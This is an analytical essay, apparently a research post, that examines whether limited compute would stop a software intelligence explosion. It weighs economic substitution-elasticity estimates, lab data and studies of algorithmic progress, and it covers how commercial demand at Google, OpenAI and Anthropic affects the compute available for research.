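In several of his replies, Davidson argues for giving the economic estimates less weight. The simplest of these is that the estimates are messy and hard to get right. This is true, but the known errors mostly push the estimates up, which favors his side. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average elasticity of 0.9. Much of that came from publication bias, since large, statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Correcting for the bias lowered the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to the better methods lowered it to 0.3.

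With *α* at 0.5, those three elasticities imply ceilings of 512, 2 and about 1.35. Taken literally, the last ceiling means that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up AI progress by only about a third. That is very hard to believe, and suggests that factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories, whichever estimate one picks.

Davidson also argues that estimates of the elasticity are higher over longer periods. If a firm hires more people this year, they have to share the machines it already has, but over time it can find ways of working that suit the new mix. Jones's *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003) models this idea with an elasticity below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years, so the bottleneck would hold at first, and then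 *ρ* would move close to 0.

Long-run data only partly support this. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) analysed 2,419 estimates for the United States and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. They rejected the Cobb–Douglas function throughout. Their range corresponds to a *ρ* of about −1.2 to −0.15, the same range Davidson gives for economic estimates in general. If he took his range from their study, it already includes the long-run effect he expects to raise it. In *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, Chirinko and Mallick (2014) designed a method to isolate long-run changes. They confirmed that short-run data bias estimates downwards, but their preferred long-run estimate was still only 0.40.

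In a later draft of the manufacturing study, Oberfield and Raval allowed for changes in the technology available to factories, and the elasticity came out between their baseline and 1. Jones's effect therefore seems to move the elasticity in the direction Davidson needs, though perhaps not far enough. An AI laboratory would also have to test its new ways of doing research, using the same scarce chips.

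He offers a more extreme example of substitution, in which a practically infinite number of AI researchers work out by thought alone what a neural network would do, so nobody needs to run it. He acknowledges that this isn't practical and means only that a hard ceiling can't be right in the absolute limit. But AI researchers also need compute to think, so they would draw on the same fixed supply, and simulating an experiment in thought would probably use far more compute than running it.

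His warning about extrapolation is stronger. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would raise it by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Economists didn't design the CES function for that range and have never tested it there. Oberfield and Raval don't fit any such function to manufacturing as a whole. Their elasticity describes how the mix of machines and workers responds to a small change in relative prices, and their study doesn't show that the response would stay the same after a thousandfold change.

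However, weak evidence for a low ceiling doesn't show that the ceiling is high. Cunningham and colleagues think the links between AI capabilities and research progress will probably change in strength over time, and that a shortage of one input could weaken them. If labour becomes harder to substitute for compute as more of it is added, the formula overestimates how much extra researchers would speed up progress.

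### Smarter and faster researchers

Factory data measure what happens when a firm has more workers, but not what happens when its workers become much cleverer and think much faster, as they would in an explosion. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

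That guess is incompatible with the formula at *ρ* = −0.4 and *α* = 0.5, because even unlimited labour gives a speed-up of only 5.7. At *ρ* = −0.2, labour would have to increase a hundredfold to match the speed-up these researchers expect from better colleagues alone. Either they overestimate how much talent matters or the formula leaves something out.

A plausible reason for the gap is that better researchers get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson suggest that plentiful AI labour would find bugs before a run begins, compare each result with everything already known, and stop a run as soon as it had answered its question. A cleverer factory worker usually has less room to get more out of the same machine. Still, eight guesses about a hypothetical company can't settle the matter, and researchers may well overrate the value of good researchers.

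Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a laboratory with a tenth of its compute would keep 40% of its pace. With *α* at 0.5, the formula gives 32% at *ρ* = 0 and 24% at *ρ* = −0.4, so they too think research depends less on compute than the borrowed estimate implies. This is another guess, and a lower *α* would fit it as well as a higher *ρ*.

### Better algorithms and cheaper experiments

Davidson's most important reply is that the bottleneck is the number of experiments, which can grow even on fixed hardware. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Eth and Davidson imagine a future in which any researcher with a laptop can train a model like GPT-3 and run experiments at that scale.

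Suppose *K* in the formula stands for the number of experiments, and that it grows tenfold while labour grows a hundredfold. At *ρ* = −0.4, research then goes about 24 times faster, compared with 3.9 times when the number of experiments is fixed. If experiments and labour grow at the same rate, there is no limit to the speed-up, whatever the value of *ρ*.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning ones close in size to the largest training runs. By the time a laptop can train GPT-3, nobody learns much about the best models by experimenting on GPT-3. If a useful experiment has to use about 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run only about a hundred at a time. Better algorithms make each experiment more advanced but don't increase that number.

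One of Davidson's two responses is that researchers may be able to run smaller and smaller experiments and extrapolate the results. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will do at a larger size is easier than telling which of two new methods will work better at that size, and small models can mislead researchers about the latter.

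Davidson also responds to the sceptic by pointing out that, over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments now than before. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, in which progress depends on near-frontier experiments alone. It is weaker evidence against a milder form, because the number of researchers rose over the same decade and, with a moderately negative *ρ*, the extra labour could have made up for fewer experiments for quite a while. Total compute also grew, which may have kept opening up easy discoveries at new scales. A laboratory during a software explosion would have the extra labour but not the new hardware.

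The sceptic's version also fits the recent growth in compute better. The CES function treats its inputs alike, so if *ρ* is strongly negative, a laboratory that keeps adding compute faster than staff should eventually find that more compute hardly helps. OpenAI probably did add compute faster than staff between 2023 and 2025, and AI researchers still want more of it. This counts against a strongly negative *ρ* if *K* means all compute. It counts much less if *K* means near-frontier experiments, because bigger models have used much of the added compute, so the number of these experiments has grown less than total compute.

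Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses laboratories' own data and finds that compute and labour are substitutes in its baseline model, but strong complements if research needs frontier-scale experiments.

More efficient training might also save time, which matters because the largest training runs last months. Eth and Davidson suggest that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could make its next training run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They expect long training runs to delay an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent it, though they consider this an open question too.

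### Research that needs few experiments

In a CES function with a negative *ρ*, the scarcest input limits output. Davidson suggests that AI research is more like a choice between several routes to progress. A laboratory could improve its prompts or its scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). It could also have its models produce better training data, or look for a kind of AI that people design directly instead of training. A shortage of compute stops an explosion only if it prevents progress by every route, because AI researchers would switch to any that still worked.

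In manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval found elasticities of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within single factories and 0.5 to 0.7 for the whole sector. The sector's figure is higher because business also moves between factories that use different mixes of workers and machines. Having several ways to make things therefore raises the elasticity, as Davidson's argument requires, but in this case it stayed below 1.

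In AI, the methods that researchers can pursue without much more compute may also yield limited progress. Prompting and scaffolding still need little compute to develop, but they can only draw out abilities that a model has or nearly has. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson also counted fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training, among the methods that don't usually need much compute. That is less true now that laboratories rely so much on reinforcement learning. The methods that produced the biggest recent gains now need more compute than they did, though AI researchers might still find others that people have neglected.

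### Davidson's estimate

Davidson's best guess is that *ρ* for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. He reached this range by asking how fast research could go if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today and compute stayed the same. He thought a ceiling below 10 times the present speed was implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. In the formula, a ceiling of 30 times corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.2.

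Davidson's view of the maximum speed is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. His range for *ρ* restates that view, so it is not independent evidence for it. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and thinks that position is worth exploring.

He also concludes that compute probably won't block an explosion in its early stages. He thinks it makes little difference where *ρ* falls within his range until labour has grown about 100,000 times. But the formula already gives a sizeable difference with a thousand times today's labour, when research goes 32 times faster at *ρ* = 0 and 10 times faster at *ρ* = −0.2.

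A tenfold speed-up would still be extraordinary, but it might not lead to an explosion. At *ρ* = −0.2 and a thousandfold increase in labour, another 1% of labour makes research only 0.2% faster. Progress would keep accelerating only if *r* were above 5, and Eth and Davidson guessed 1 to 4 even before allowing for fixed hardware. At that end of his range, Davidson's case therefore depends on experiments needing less compute as algorithms improve, and on those smaller experiments still being worth running.

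In Forethought's note, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks, though he calls these numbers very tentative. He defines such an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware.

This is a demanding definition. Software efficiency doubles about every six months on Eth and Davidson's estimate, so a 100,000-fold gain would normally take a little over eight years. If efficiency grew more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost 13. To achieve that gain in one year, research would have to average between 8 and 13 times its present speed, even if ideas got no harder to find. With *α* at 0.5 and a fixed number of experiments, this is impossible at *ρ* = −0.4, because research could never exceed 5.7 times its present speed. At *ρ*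 = −0.2, the laboratory would need hundreds or thousands of times today's research labour from the start of the year.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will.

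## What do data say about replacing compute with research labour?

Davidson and Epoch AI relied on evidence from factories and on judgement because nobody had estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu first attempted this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four laboratories, and produced two estimates. The first, about 2.6, would mean that a laboratory short of compute could make up for it with more researchers. The second, about zero, would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

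In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity above 1 makes an explosion possible as long as the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. With an elasticity below 1, progress can explode only if each advance makes the next one easier. A fixed staff of human researchers would then eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Estimating the elasticity from prices

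A laboratory that wants its research done as cheaply as possible will buy more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to staff. How much more it buys depends on how well compute can stand in for people. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated the elasticity from past purchases, using the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r).

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage, *r* is the price of a unit of compute, and *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity. If *σ* is 2, for example, compute per employee quadruples when wages double relative to the price of compute.

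The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the listed dates give only 25. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. For DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, they calculated average wages from total staff costs in financial statements. They filled the gaps in the wage data with job adverts, news reports and salary websites. They priced compute using rental rates at each company's cloud provider, adjusted for the speed of the chips the company was probably using.

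Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu estimated it as a third of the total training compute for each company's models that year, because The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year.

The leaked spending figures match this ratio, but Epoch AI later estimated from them that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the true ratio never changed, using the wrong one is harmless because it only alters the constant in the equation. But the true ratio probably changed, as it did between generations of Olmo models.

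### Why the answer reverses

The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when calculated by simulation. Even with the larger error, the 95% range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9, so the estimate suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. In Davidson's formula with *α* at 0.5, an elasticity of 2.58 means that a hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 35 times faster, with no ceiling on the speed-up from adding more labour.

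The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by the compute in a laboratory's training runs, *T*, to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could afford. They allowed for researchers learning from smaller runs, but assumed that the size of this advantage stayed fixed. The equation becomes

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T.

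This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

A hypothetical example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Over several years, a laboratory's wages stay constant while the price of compute falls by 90%. Its staff grows fivefold, and its research compute and training runs each grow a thousandfold.

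In the baseline model, labour has become 10 times more expensive relative to compute, and the laboratory uses 200 times as much compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution between them is log 200 / log 10, or 2.3. As compute became relatively cheaper, the laboratory bought so much more of it that compute's share of the budget rose, which happens when one input is a good substitute for the other.

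In the second model, a near-frontier experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute as before, and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much, so the experiment costs 100 times as much. The laboratory runs the same number of experiments with five times the staff, or a fifth as many per employee. The elasticity is log 5 / log 100, or 0.35. Experiments per employee fell by a much smaller factor than the cost of an experiment rose, which suggests that the laboratory couldn't do without the experiments.

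The baseline model has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation lowered the estimated effect of prices from 2.58 to −0.10. If the model were right, the effect shouldn't have changed. The second model has a more basic problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so every laboratory in their data had enough compute for the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The model's very close fit isn't reassuring either, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

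They also repeated the estimates with different data and methods. The standard errors in brackets are the ordinary ones, not those from simulations.

| Version | Baseline model | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
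| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the baseline estimate varies more than that suggests. With compute prices calculated differently, it falls to 0.89, just low enough to make compute and research labour complements. That corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.12, within Davidson's range, and to a ceiling of around 300 times today's speed. In data from 2020 onwards, the baseline estimate can't be distinguished from 1. The near-frontier estimate is more stable, but every version relies on the same assumption about research compute.

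Whitfill and Wu acknowledge several other weaknesses. They had only four companies and a few years of data, and the growth of training runs explains much of the variation. They treated all workers as equally good and assumed that the elasticity stays constant. Researchers who get better at using compute may also both earn more and use more of it, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. They tried to address this by predicting prices from local wages. The method also relies on laboratories choosing between people and chips based on price, but after ChatGPT's release, a laboratory might have bought chips to serve customers, or hired slowly because it couldn't absorb more people.

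In another criticism, *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the CES function itself describes research over a single period, whereas an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas make the same chips and researchers more productive later. This only partly applies to Whitfill and Wu, who let new ideas increase the supply of AI labour. But they don't let better algorithms increase the amount of useful experimenting a fixed stock of chips can do, which is Davidson's main hope.

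Whitfill and Wu later called their findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with Cunningham. Cunningham and colleagues say it remains unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow. That depends partly on whether an improvement that works in a small model works equally well in a large one.

### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

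*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where past efficiency gains came from. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

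Most of the tested changes, such as better ways of normalising signals inside the network, each made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the older type of network that the Transformer replaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, brings the total to about 76, almost 300 times less than the earlier estimate.

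Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used for notable models in 2023 gives a gap of 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured logarithmically.

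The reconstructed gain at the frontier is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite this study for annual rates of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 at the frontier, but its current text gives the slightly lower frontier rate of 2.1. In a tiny training run, the gain over the same period might be only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

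Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found a similar division. Three improvements that don't depend on scale made a small model about 3.5 times more efficient, while improvements that do can increase efficiency 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. In practice there is no sharp line between the two kinds.

This supports the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second model. Gundlach and colleagues even think some algorithms may do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. But they noticed the Transformer's growing advantage in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by today's standards. If their extrapolation is reliable, researchers can sometimes detect such an advantage with little compute by comparing models of several small sizes; otherwise, the 352-fold figure is in doubt.

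Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to more than a million times the compute at which their fitted curves begin, so a small error in the slope could make a large difference to the result. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with Transformers. The study didn't test improvements in data, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models and the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

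### If training compute stopped growing

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually treat a model's capabilities, *C*, as the product of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training compute, *T*:

C = A × T.

With this formula, better algorithms go on helping however long compute stays fixed. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

The term min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of *A* and *T*. Suppose *T* is 100, in arbitrary units. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* any further achieves nothing, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better algorithm. If the laboratory then doubles its training compute to 200, an algorithm with *A* at 200 brings capabilities to 40,000. For any fixed *T*, capabilities cannot exceed *T*², so even if automated researchers discovered far better algorithms,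 the laboratory could still have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

Whitfill and Wu asked whether labour can replace compute in experiments. In this model, even researchers who needed no experiments would be limited by the size of their training runs. They could make those runs bigger with chips taken from experiments, but if final runs use a tenth of research compute, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024, the runs could grow at most tenfold.

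As long as *A* is below *T*, the two formulas give the same result, so steady progress in the past is consistent with both. Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues conclusively rules out the first formula. "Conclusively" seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models, and even if the first formula is wrong, the extreme alternative could also be wrong.

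They also offer a different explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. Laboratories that expected compute to stay fixed would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more from small training runs, as some academics do now. An explosion might then still be possible, but past progress would be a poor guide to it, since the best-funded researchers have had little reason to look for such algorithms.

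Some forecasts assume an answer to this question. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending only on experiment compute, with no separate contribution from labour. They say they chose this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the calculation. Their model can be used to estimate how much a compute slowdown would matter if the assumption were true, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

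### Experiments that could settle it

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that we have already learned most of what we can from statistics on past research. They had earlier used data on OpenAI's staff, compute spending and training efficiency to estimate *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of research effort. Their estimate was just below 1, very close to the threshold for accelerating progress. The data leave out everything OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere, and Ho and Whitfill think this probably makes the estimate too low.

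One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Other proposed tests would measure how well improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. Few organisations could run these tests at the frontier, because that takes a frontier-sized training run.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well as compute. They expect this to be expensive, so a laboratory might vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

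Doubling a laboratory's staff would be a weak test of the elasticity. In the formula with *α* at 0.5, twice the labour makes research 1.38 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.7, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.47 times if it is 2.58. Only a huge trial could tell these apart, although a smaller one could probably rule out perfect complements, for which extra labour brings no speed-up. The differences are much larger with a hundred times the labour, which makes research about 3.7, 10 and 35 times as fast. The only practical way for a laboratory to add that much labour is to use AI.

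Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, who expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but also thought that AI could extract much more insight from the same compute. The interviews suggested that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. If those speeds were ceilings, they would correspond to elasticities of substitution of about 0.5 to 0.8 with *α* at 0.5. These figures are based on opinion, because nobody has yet observed research with abundant AI labour.

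*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in models, from GPT-2 to the newer OLMo-2, with improvements in training text, from a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit to much larger and better-filtered collections available by 2025. Taken at face value, the result suggests that better data brought most of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2024, though Patel and Han call that reading naive.

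Patel and Han's result is compatible with the large role that Gundlach and colleagues give the Transformer, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the comparison starts after that change. Gundlach and colleagues also found only modest gains from later improvements to the network itself. Ho and Whitfill thought that a large role for data would make an explosion less likely. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but think AI might be able to automate the production of data for later training stages.

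METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared human and AI labour on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with contributors that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent found easy improvements cheaply, but its progress had nearly stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. That budget covered running the agent and its experiments, so the agent seems to have run out of good ideas before it ran out of compute. However, this was a single run, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study measures AI working alone, while researchers normally use it as a tool.

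METR's comparison is better evidence about the quality of AI labour than about how far labour can replace compute. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour. The paper's model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour, and it leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

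## Do commercial products slow research or pay for it?

If researchers can't do without experiments, other demands for chips can slow their work. Commercial laboratories have to keep models running for customers, and FutureSearch expected many of them to put that business ahead of automating their own research. But customers also pay for chips, so a laboratory's research compute could grow every year even if research gets a shrinking share of the total.

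A product can take chips, people and time away from research. A chip being used to serve customers can't run an experiment. Engineers who could be building training systems have to keep the service running and add the features customers ask for. A company that has to release a better model every few months will also favour projects that can finish in time over ones that might take two years and then fail. That preference is hard to see from outside, because research spending can stay the same while the research gets less ambitious.

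### Google's researchers

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has agreed to share them with companies such as Anthropic and Meta, but the company's researchers still don't have enough of them. Several who quit explained their reasons in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times in May 2026.

One of them, Andrew Dai, had noticed the previous summer that neither Gemini, Google's main model, nor rivals' models could tell from photos of a board game who was winning. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, so he left and founded Elorian, a visual-reasoning start-up. Google lost the research, but it continued at Elorian, although starting a company probably delayed it.

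Dai said that Google paused some projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. This is the clearest evidence of lost research in any of these accounts. But commercial demand was only an indirect cause, since the chips went to training a model that Google built partly to sell.

Dai also described a shift towards shorter projects. Researchers who want more compute now often choose questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because those are easier to justify to Google's leaders. At Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, each researcher used to get credits to spend on chips in an internal market. Researchers could pool their credits or borrow from teammates who were asleep or on holiday, so they needed only a few colleagues' support to try an odd idea. Google still keeps some compute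 for individual researchers, but there is less of it when a large model is training.

Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He and Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and in 2024 they left to found Reflection AI. Reinforcement learning soon became central to the best models, so Google may have lost time by giving it too little compute. The field as a whole lost less, because Google's rivals were also pursuing the method. As founders of a new company, Antonoglou and Laskin also have an interest in describing their old employer as short-sighted.

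Google replied that it balances customers' current needs with long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the company makes sure Google DeepMind can build cutting-edge models. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give its main model ample computing power and leave little for anything else.

Noam Shazeer's departure is weaker evidence of lost research, because the project that received the compute taken from his team may have been just as valuable, and OpenAI gained him when he left Google. Hindustan Times also reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important. Some of these decisions therefore depend more on whose judgement prevails than on customers.

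The TPUs that Google rents out may still be used for research. When Anthropic rents them, Google's researchers lose access, but Anthropic's researchers may gain it. SpaceXAI, another leading developer, has also leased a large amount of computing power to Anthropic. Meta considered doing the same but decided against it for now.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI closed its video-generation app, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products that would run on a new model. The closure shows that OpenAI was short of compute, but not that it gave up any research, since the chips went from one product to others.

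The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an investor that the company was making hard choices about "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute", Hindustan Times reported in April 2026. Those things could include experiments, but they could equally be new products or bigger customers. A finance chief also has a reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply.

The evidence about staff is weaker. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that some researchers at the top laboratories work on language models because that is the priority, although they would rather study something else. The work brings compute and promotion, and people who refuse it may get no chips. This describes movement between kinds of research. None of these accounts includes a count of engineers who moved from research to products, so the claim that products take staff away from research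 still rests mostly on argument.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which meant disclosing its finances. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the filing to work out how the company had divided its spending on compute and infrastructure. The figures for free access and for research are the outlet's estimates.

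| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) | 4.9 times |
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |

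Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, yet the share of compute used to serve paying customers fell, so commercial growth doesn't have to take compute away from research. At OpenAI, by contrast, the share used for running models had been rising.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity for its customers. The company buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand grew faster than it had planned for. In March 2026 it began limiting how much customers could use on weekday mornings. Its API worked 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, with almost 23 hours of downtime. Business customers typically expect 99.99%, which would allow about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. Some of them switched to other companies' models.

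Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. "Internal use" also includes staff using Claude for work other than research. The figures end in June, and customers' share has probably risen since, because Anthropic spent $5 billion the following quarter on short-term compute contracts, which it typically uses when demand exceeds its planned capacity.

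### Who has been paying

Until 2026, investors paid for most of the research at the two best-documented laboratories. The last column below shows revenue as a share of total operating costs, including staff, marketing and the cost of serving customers.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
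| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | 38% |

Anthropic's annual figures, reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), are the most reliable because American rules require audited annual accounts for a stock market listing, but its 2026 figures are unaudited. The OpenAI figures come from an audited statement that OpenAI never filed publicly. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them.

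Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this has little to do with research. About $94 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge. As the company's value rose, so did the value of notes that investors can convert into its shares, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

At Anthropic, at least, products had begun to pay for research by mid-2026. In the first half of that year, the company had about 66% of its revenue left after serving customers, marketing and paying partners who resell its models. This was almost $11 billion, compared with at least $5.9 billion spent on compute for training, research and internal use.

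Revenue also attracts investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). A week before its share sale, it expected another $84.6 billion after fees from the sale and a private placement (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The two sums together are about four times its revenue over the 12 months to September. Some of the money returns to investors, since Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Researchers can use the chips whoever funds them, but money from a supplier is weaker evidence that the business can pay for itself.

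### Buying chips takes time

Even a company with plenty of money can't get more chips immediately at a normal price. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though its revenue grew by 47%. The company mainly blamed short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity contracted for several years (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also blamed a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would still have made a profit.

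To avoid paying those prices, Anthropic has signed long contracts. By November its commitments came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about four times its annual rate of compute spending in early 2026. Tully found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of its main contracts by value, so it will owe that money even if customers leave. Weak sales might free chips for research, as long as the company could still pay for them.

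The chips might also arrive late. Some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on borrowed money to build capacity, and Anthropic has warned investors that it could get less than it ordered if lenders cut back. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reported that investors were increasingly worried about this kind of borrowing.

### A smaller share of a larger supply

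Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 60 of them for research. A year later it has 330 units, 3.3 times as much, but uses only 40% for research. Research now has 132 units, 2.2 times as many as before, even though customers use most of the compute. Research compute would stop growing only if its share fell to about 18%.

The 3.3-fold growth is Epoch AI's figure for the world's AI chips. If growth were 2.5-fold, which is closer to the recent rate, research compute would still grow about 1.7-fold. It would stop growing if research's share of compute fell to 24%.

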